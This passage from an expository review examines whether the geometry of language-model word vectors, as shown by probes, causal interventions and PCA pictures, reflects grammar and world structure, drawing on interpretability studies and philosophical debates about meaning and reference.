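In the repeat of INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the large drops in those columns are not evidence about grammar. The two newer methods give smaller but much more convincing effects. Removing the 45 directions that separate the parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by about 20 points, while removing 45 random directions hardly changed it. The figures come from single runs, though the researchers say other runs gave similar results.

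Phrase boundaries couldn't be retested because the data were no longer available. INLP had removed only 35 and 52 directions for those properties and did almost no harm, so a more precise method would probably not do more harm.

Mean projection is especially relevant to pictures because it removes the differences between the centres of labelled groups. If a picture shows two groups, researchers can use mean projection to merge their centres and test whether the model's predictions change.

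### Moving a vector across a boundary

Erasing a property can show that it matters, but not that the model uses it correctly. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues changed the property's value instead. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should be *is*, because its subject is *skater*. If BERT treated the gap as part of the relative clause "the officers love", it would be more likely to choose *are*.

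The researchers used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. All the verbs in the training sentences were in the past tense, so the directions were unlikely to contain information about singular and plural. They then split the vector at the gap into a part *n* that is unrelated to those directions and a part along each direction *w*, a vector of length 1. To make BERT treat the gap as inside the clause, they computed

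h⁺ = n + 4 Σ |⟨h, w⟩| w

and to make it treat the gap as outside, they used a minus sign instead. With one unrelated coordinate and one clause coordinate, a vector (5, −0.5) outside the clause would become (5, 2) or (5, −2). The researchers put the new vector into one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured the probability of an error as the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of *is* and *are*.

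Before the change, the probability of an error was 8% when the two nouns differed in number. Moving the vector into the clause at layer 7 raised that probability by 14 percentage points. Moving the vector further out of the clause lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but it was already low. For sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, moving the vector further out lowered the probability of an error by up to 16 points.

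Two controls support this result. When both nouns had the same number, as in "The officers that love the skaters", the change made no significant difference, which is correct because the verb is plural either way. Changes along random directions had only very small effects, which didn't follow the expected pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent being inside a relative clause in a partly general way.

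The change had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8, although probes could detect clause boundaries in every layer. In BERT-large, the effective layers were 12 to 17 of 24. These are roughly the layers where structural probes recover syntax trees best. The lack of effect in other layers is weaker evidence than the effects in these, because the method makes only linear changes and later layers could use the same information nonlinearly.

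### Large components and small ones

The most visible pattern in a picture may not be the most important to the model's computation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to answer two questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones: an easy one, the value of one particular digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to answer both perfectly, even for lists that were not in its training data.

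The two answers were equally important, since each determined one of the network's two outputs. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. A PCA picture showed two clean groups based on the easy answer and no sign of the hard one, which appeared only in later components.

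Part of the difference arose because the network learned the easy question first, and the variance linked to it kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap, but the easy answer still accounted for more of the variance. Another reason is that a network can compute a complicated answer in several ways. To check whether exactly one of two digits is 1, it can test for "at least one but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different patterns in the vectors, and a network that mixes them spreads the variance over more directions.

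The bias also affects the comparison of similarity tables. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question, while networks trained only on the hard question didn't look much like one another. The modest match between BERT's colour terms and measured colours is therefore weak evidence about how much BERT uses colour, because colour could account for a small part of the variance and still determine whether BERT gives the right answer in a sentence about paint.

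Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, and features that occurred more often in the training data tended to account for more variance. But they used controlled tasks rather than gap-filling in ordinary text, and some combinations of network and task reversed the bias. Removing BERT's outlier dimensions showed that large components can also matter a great deal, so a component's size alone doesn't show whether it is important.

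Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The intermediate values look like noise, so a picture of them would show no useful groups, but the decrypted result is correct.

Even if a simplified model closely matches the original on ordinary text, the components it leaves out may still matter. Suppose researchers keep only the largest components of a model's vectors and drop a small one that affects the choice of verb only after a relative clause. If 1% of the sentences in familiar text contain such a clause before the verb, the simplified model's verb choices will match the original's in at least 99% of sentences. In a collection where half the sentences contain one, they could differ in up to half. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Friedman and others on mismatches between a network's internal structure and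 its behaviour, which arise especially when new data differ from the training data.

### Can a model do without meaningful vocabulary vectors?

The groups in a picture of vocabulary vectors may be useful to a model without being necessary. Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested this in small autoregressive models by basing each token's input vector on its appearance. He drew each token as a 32-by-32-pixel image, turned the pixels into a list of 1,024 numbers, and applied PCA to the lists for all tokens. The resulting vectors stayed fixed while the rest of the model trained.

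The training loss of the model with fixed input vectors made from images fell almost exactly as it did for a model with ordinary, trainable ones. Even fixed vectors made from random pixels worked, although training was 5 to 10 times slower. A t-SNE picture of the image vectors shows them grouped by token length instead of meaning. So a model can learn to predict text even if its input vectors aren't arranged by meaning, as long as they distinguish the tokens, because its layers can learn the other information it needs.

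Bochkov goes further and argues that trainable vectors hinder reasoning, citing a model with fixed vectors that scored 22.3% on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, while its trainable counterpart scored 11.4%. But both models scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing, since MMLU questions have four options, and the difference between them may reflect the format of their answers more than their reasoning.

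The experiment also doesn't rule out that BERT uses the arrangement of its vocabulary, since a model can depend on something that a differently trained model doesn't need. Because of BERT's shared table, training also tends to group words that fit the same gaps, and fixing another model's input vectors doesn't change that. To test BERT itself, researchers would have to change the groups in the trained model and measure its predictions.

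### A curve used in a calculation

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete link between a picture and a calculation, though it concerns an autoregressive model. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how long the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needs ten, so the model should start a new line.

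The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. Using PCA, they found that these averages form a twisting curve, with six components capturing 95% of the variance. A linear probe could predict the count from the vectors with an R² of 0.985, but this result didn't reveal the curve and might suggest a straight line.

A curve like this could be a by-product of ordered data, as with the arch of the 100 invented years, so the researchers tested whether the model used it. Removing the curve's main components in an early layer made predictions much worse than removing random directions did, but only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also changed the apparent count in the example by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average for another number. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they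 altered only the six main components.

They then explained why the curve is useful. If the model stored each number as a position on a straight line, a dot product would simply multiply the count by the line width. A count of 42 with a width of 50 gives 2,100, while 45 with a width of 60 gives 2,700, although that line has more room left. On a circle, two points at angles *a* and *b* have the dot product

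cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b)

which is highest when the angles match. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some attention units use the same principle. They rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the match is best when the count is slightly below the line width. Several units with different offsets together give a good estimate of the remaining space.

The explanation also led to a correct prediction about the model's errors. Some of the attention units involved also respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the example drew the units' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

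Character counts suit this approach unusually well because researchers know the correct count for every token and can replace one count with another. Gurnee and colleagues say the approach becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to describe with a numerical scale.

### A test for natural and manmade things

We found no causal test of whether a masked model uses the distinction between natural and manmade things. The closest work is on common sense more generally. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) swapped internal vectors between versions of a sentence with different context words and measured how this changed a masked model's preference for the right referent. The same kind of swap could test the natural–manmade distinction, but it would have to separate that distinction from other differences between the nouns.

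One possible test uses sentences such as "The cave was ___ centuries ago" and "The tunnel was ___ centuries ago". *Formed* is a better guess for the cave and *built* for the tunnel. Researchers could find the direction from natural to manmade nouns in a middle layer, using animals, plants, tools and vehicles but no landforms or buildings. They could then move the vector of *cave* along that direction and check whether *built* became more likely relative to *formed*.

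Random directions would again serve as a control. A stricter control would be a direction that separates animals and tools from plants and vehicles, because it comes from the same nouns but has natural and manmade things on both sides. The test should also include guesses unrelated to origin, such as *large* and *small* in "The cave was very ___", which should hardly change. If the effect appeared only with a direction learned from landforms and buildings, BERT might store information about caves and tunnels separately, without a general distinction between natural and manmade things.

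## Does the arrangement show that a model knows how the world is structured?

The claim that a model "knows" how the world is structured can mean at least four things, some of which need much stronger evidence than others. The months of the year are a convenient example because their order is undisputed and their vectors form a circle in some language models.

### Four claims

| Claim | What it would mean for the months | Evidence that would count |
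|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world can be recovered from the vectors | A probe can tell from the vector of *March* that it is the third month | Accurate answers for words left out of the fitting, clearly better than those from static vectors or an untrained model |
| The arrangement mirrors relations in the world | The vectors lie in calendar order, with December next to January | Distances in the full space that match an outside standard without being fitted to it |
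| The model uses the arrangement | Moving the vector of *March* a quarter of the way round the circle makes the model treat it as June | A change in the right predictions and no others, with random changes as a control |
| The model applies it correctly in new situations | If a story adds a new month after March, the model works out that April now comes two months after March | Correct predictions where familiar word patterns would give the wrong answer |

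A model could answer every question like "Which month comes five months after November?" without arranging the months in a circle, by memorising 132 answers (12 months times 11 intervals). Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that a circle makes such sums more efficient. On a circle, adding five months is always a rotation of 150 degrees, whatever the starting month. But Lampinen and colleagues found that information a network depends on can account for too little of the variance to show in a picture, so the lack of a circle in a picture is weak evidence that a model can't work with months.

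### Knowing words and knowing things

Zimmerman and colleagues see "tantalizing hints of an underlying world model" in their maps of single words. Their argument doesn't depend on the split between manmade and natural things in the map of *bank*, which has other explanations. They argue that the boundary between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world is porous. To fill the gap in "She left the ice in the sun and it ___", a model has to rate *melted* as more likely than *froze*, which reflects both how people use the word *ice* and how ice behaves. A model that filled all such gaps well would contain many facts about the world in some form.

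Zimmerman and colleagues follow the philosopher Diego Marconi in distinguishing between inferential and referential competence. Inferential competence is the ability to relate words to one another, such as knowing that a bear is an animal and may be dangerous. Referential competence is the ability to apply words to things, such as pointing to the bear in a photograph. They think that text can be enough for inferential competence, but that referential competence needs another source, such as images.

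Their example is the letter *c*. A model trained only on text can't see the letter's shape, but it can receive a description of it as round like an oval, with a piece missing on the right. They see no obvious limit to how good such a description could become. It may be enough for many tasks, but it is still different from seeing the letter.

Pictures of word vectors show relations among words, so they can be evidence only of inferential competence. A model could represent the correct distances between all the cities of Europe and still be unable to recognise any of them in a photograph.

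### The case that form is not enough

The best-known argument against learning meaning from text is about this missing link to things. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i). Here *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to achieve by using it. The intent behind "Open the window!" involves a real window. Training text contains only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no quantity of expressions can reveal what they are paired with.

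They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen either island. It then cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers, and it handles small talk well. When the remaining speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because such replies followed similar messages before. But it can't build the catapult, because it doesn't know what *rope* and *coconut* refer to. When the speaker asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

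Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. But companies also train many of them on images and on people's feedback, so their success doesn't show whether an argument about text alone is right.

The more precise version of the argument uses programming. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on a public website but never sees a program run. Bender and Koller argue that it could not learn to execute a program, because the code doesn't include the results. They consider the objection that public code contains unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. They reply that a learner can benefit from these tests only if its designers have equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which already gives it some information beyond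 form.

This reply is less convincing for a model that predicts text. If programs often appear with their expected results, working out the result helps the model predict the next token, even without an explanation of what a unit test is. English text also records some of the links between words and the world, in captions, weather reports and lists of coordinates. But these records are also text, so the octopus could read all of them and still be unable to recognise a coconut.

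The argument is therefore strong against the claim that a model knows what words refer to, but weaker against the claim that its vectors mirror relations in the world. Bender and Koller accept that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in that similarity reflects part of it. They call this reflection potentially useful but incomplete.

### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. The word *justice* does not refer to an object, and people can think about an accordion the size of an aphid although none exists. Even the meaning of *postage stamp* depends less on the objects than one might expect. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, and intelligent ants could use scents instead of paper. People would still call these things stamps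 because they have the same role. Someone pays for one and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Similarly, students can reason with *f = ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration, although few of them could say what mass ultimately is. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. The octopus lacks that part for *coconut*, much as people once didn't know that water is H₂O, but the word still has meaning in both cases.

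They conclude that a model's training data and objective can't settle what it means, and that the evidence has to come from how its internal states relate to one another. This makes the arrangement of the vectors directly relevant, but distances leave out the type and direction of relations between concepts, just as they do for grammatical relations. Distances don't show, for example, that people stick stamps on letters rather than letters on stamps. Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, similarly found that language models matched human judgements of word similarity fairly well but fell short in many other respects.

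Piantadosi and Hill also explain that text might reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts shape what they write. Similarly, a scientist can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon because gravity produced the moon's movements. They compare text to a low-dimensional projection of thought, and cite mathematical results showing that such a projection can sometimes reveal the hidden system behind it.

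A pendulum shows how this can work. Its state consists of a position and a velocity. In suitable units, the position at time *t* is cos *t* and the velocity is −sin *t*. A position of 0.5 alone doesn't show whether the pendulum is moving left or right. But the position a quarter of a swing later is

cos(t + π/2) = −sin t

which equals the velocity now. Two readings of the position therefore recover the whole state, although nobody measured the velocity. The result depends on the pendulum following a fixed rule. Writers choose their topics, make mistakes and tell lies, so the mathematics shows that rich information can survive in a poor-looking record, not that it survives in text.

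### A copy of the text or of the world?

Karkada and colleagues conclude that shapes such as the circle of months "originate in the statistical symmetries of natural language". In their own explanation, though, the time of year affects which words people write, so the pattern that the model copies from text has a cause outside text. For example, people write about skiing in December because there is snow on the mountains.

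A defender of the models can say that a text model learns how the world is structured by absorbing the statistics of text. People also learn about the world from marks on a page. Someone who learns from an atlas that Peru is south of Ecuador has learned a fact about South America.

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, suggests that this learning might work like the scientific method of changing one circumstance at a time. In the sentence about ice in the sun, replacing *ice* with *stone* changes the best guess for the gap, while replacing *She* with *He* does not. From enough varied text, a model can learn which words make a difference to the rest of a passage. Pietsch argues that learning this recovers causal structure in text, and that the structure represents relations in the world if the training texts are adequately chosen.

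That condition is hard to meet, because people don't mention things in proportion to how often they occur. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs. Suppose that 1,000 dogs in a million have three legs, and that writers mention the number of legs for one in ten of those dogs but only one in 100,000 of the others. The text will then contain 100 mentions of three-legged dogs and about 10 of four-legged ones. A model that gives *three* a higher probability than *four* in "a ___-legged dog" matches the text, but to represent dogs correctly it also has to separate what is common from what is worth mentioning. Other text can help, such as a biology book that says how many legs dogs have, but the model then has to connect that statement with the mentions of particular dogs.

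The most informative cases are therefore those where the counts in text don't match the facts. If a model's vectors follow the facts in these cases, the model has done more than copy the most direct counts. If they follow the counts, their agreement with the facts elsewhere may only show that writers usually describe the world accurately.

Even a perfect match between the arrangement and the world wouldn't show that the model knows how the world is structured, in the ordinary sense of knowing. A tree's rings satisfy the claims about recovery and mirroring, because their widths match past rainfall and a scientist can read the rainfall from them, but nobody would say that the tree knows its weather history. A language model differs from the tree only if it also uses the information.

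### Can a shape determine what it is about?

A circle of twelve evenly spaced points fits both the months of the year and the hours on a clock face, and the distances alone don't show which it represents. Even if we know that the points are months, we can assign the names in 24 ways (12 rotations and their mirror images) without changing the distances between neighbouring months.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a general form of this problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's view that we learn only the structure of the world from physics. Given enough objects, we can always define relations among them with any structure we choose. Unless we specify which relations count, we therefore learn from the claim that the world has a certain structure almost nothing beyond how many objects there are. Similarly, researchers who may choose the relation after seeing a picture of word vectors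 can find some relation in the world that fits it.

One reply is that the year and the clock face stop looking alike once more words are included, because *December* is related to *ski* and *noon* to *lunch*. Irregular distances also help. If three towns are 30, 40 and 50 kilometres apart, only one assignment of their names fits all the distances. A network of tens of thousands of words might likewise be so irregular that it fits the world in only one way.

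Machine translation provides some evidence for this. Piantadosi and Hill cite work that aligned word vectors from two languages well enough to translate between them, without prior information about which words corresponded. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated text, they would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

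*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) extends the argument from pairs of languages to text and images. It reports that simple linear maps closely align vectors from a language model with vectors from a separate vision model. The paper takes this as strong evidence that text vectors contain enough relational structure to approximate grounding in the senses. On this view, text gives the octopus more information than Bender and Koller allow. If photographs and words had the same pattern of distances, a system could pair them by finding the assignment that fits, without anyone naming any of the objects.

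How much an alignment shows depends on how researchers find it. Fitting a linear map usually takes known pairs, such as photographs of bears and the word *bear*, and those pairs supply the link to the world that text lacks. As with the 18 colour terms, a good fit to the known pairs proves little, so the evidence has to come from pairs left out of the fitting. Even a good score on those pairs shows only that the words would be easy to connect to images, not that the language model has connected them.

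*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that a model's vectors can be about things in the world, regardless of how people interpret them, if they meet two conditions. The conditions come from teleosemantics, a theory that explains what a state represents by its function. Roughly, the state must carry information about the thing through some causal connection, and a process of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. On this view, reference depends on a vector's history and function, and a resemblance between the arrangement of the vectors and the structure of the world isn't sufficient.

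*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a further reply by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived them, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. A model trained on the community's writing might inherit reference in the same way. If so, *Andromeda* could refer to the galaxy even if its vector were in an odd place. Both theories make the picture matter less to the question of reference, though it could still show how accurate a model's information is.

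Language-processing researchers, like philosophers, disagree about this. In a 2022 survey reported in the same book, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If text and images both come from the same world, models trained separately on each might end up with similar vectors. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that images and texts are different projections of one underlying reality, and that models converge on a representation of that reality as they become larger and more capable.

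The main evidence is that language models that are better at their task also match vision models more closely. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports this finding, along with later support from Maniparambil and colleagues across various designs and training methods. It also describes a 2022 experiment in which a single linear map carried vectors from a vision model into a language model. The combined system could describe images and answer questions about them without changes to either model.

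Huh and colleagues measured the match by comparing neighbours. For each of about 1,000 captioned pictures, they listed the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score is the average share of items that appear in both lists, which would be about 0.01 by chance and 1 for identical neighbourhoods. The best pairs of models reached only about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten on average. The trend supports convergence, but the models' arrangements are still far from identical.

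*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds evidence about how models use their vectors. For each word, it finds the direction inside a model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. It does the same for the classes in an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including those for words not used in the fitting. This is a demanding test because a rotation can't change the angles between directions, so the angles in the two models must already roughly match.

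The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one image region inside a model that handles both images and text. This changed the object that the model reported in that region and nowhere else. The direction had the expected effect in the second model, which is stronger evidence than resemblance alone. But the second model has learned language too, so some of the agreement may come from both models having learned from text.

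*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) accepts that models converge but disputes what this implies. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their vectors were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. The similarity was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models also resembled one another to some extent, so part of the similarity comes from their shared design. The paper compares the models to animals whose eyes and early visual processing are similar but whose planning and movement differ greatly.

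The paper concludes that the remaining similarity reflects shared architecture and shared data, and isn't evidence of a common model of reality. The comparison with untrained models supports the claim about architecture. The claim about data is harder to accept as a refutation, since defenders of the hypothesis think the data are similar because they come from one world. The study also compared language models only with one another, so it can't explain why they match vision models.

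That match could come from human interests rather than from the world itself. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they take many more pictures of dogs than of drains, so photographs and text share those interests as well as a physical world. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Any two Mercator maps of the world show Greenland as about as large as Africa, although Africa is about 14 times larger.

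*Brain-Language Model Alignment* derives a further prediction from the hypothesis. If larger and better models approach an ideal representation of reality, and brains share it, then such models should also match brain activity more closely. People's brains and texts are similar because both reflect what people pay attention to, so a closer match would support the hypothesis less strongly than the lack of one would count against it.

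### Applying a rule to new cases

Accurate prediction and a convincing arrangement can coexist with failure on a task that requires the same underlying rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues demonstrated this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), using networks trained on sequences other than text. In one experiment, they trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Johannes Kepler's ellipses also predict positions, but they don't mention forces. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force

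F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

The network was then trained further to predict the force on a planet. If it had captured Newton's law, it should have learned this easily. Instead, the formulas that best described its predictions looked nothing like Newton's and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to use different shortcuts for different cases.

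Networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were possible next, possibly because predicting the next move doesn't require telling such boards apart. Similarly, a model trained on text can give two words the same vector if they are equally likely in every gap, even if they name different things.

The orbit results show that near-perfect prediction isn't enough to establish that a network has learned the rule behind the data. These experiments don't show that language models lack general rules, because the networks were autoregressive, trained on narrow tasks and much smaller than current language models. The extra training may also have failed to draw out something the networks had learned.

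Other networks have gone beyond what is explicit in their data. Piantadosi and Hill point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Some proteins fold around a zinc ion, and AlphaFold often arranges the surrounding parts correctly, with space for the ion, although its training data included no zinc. But the proteins it learned from had folded around real zinc, which left traces in their shapes. Piantadosi and Hill expect the same kind of inference from text, though a new protein with familiar traces is an easier test than a new task.

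A comparable test for a masked model could use an invented town. Researchers would give BERT the text "Lorvik is a few kilometres from Paris. The nearest other city is ___" and compare the probabilities of *London* and *Rouen*. Text links Paris with London far more often than with Rouen, but Rouen is about a third as far away. Because *London* is the more common word, the researchers should measure how much each name's probability rises when the first sentence mentions Paris instead of Rome. *London* would rise more if the model relied on which names appear together, and *Rouen* would rise more if it used the cities' locations. Repeating this with many pairs in which the nearer city is the less strongly associated one would test whether the model uses the geography that probes find in its vectors to answer questions about an unfamiliar place.
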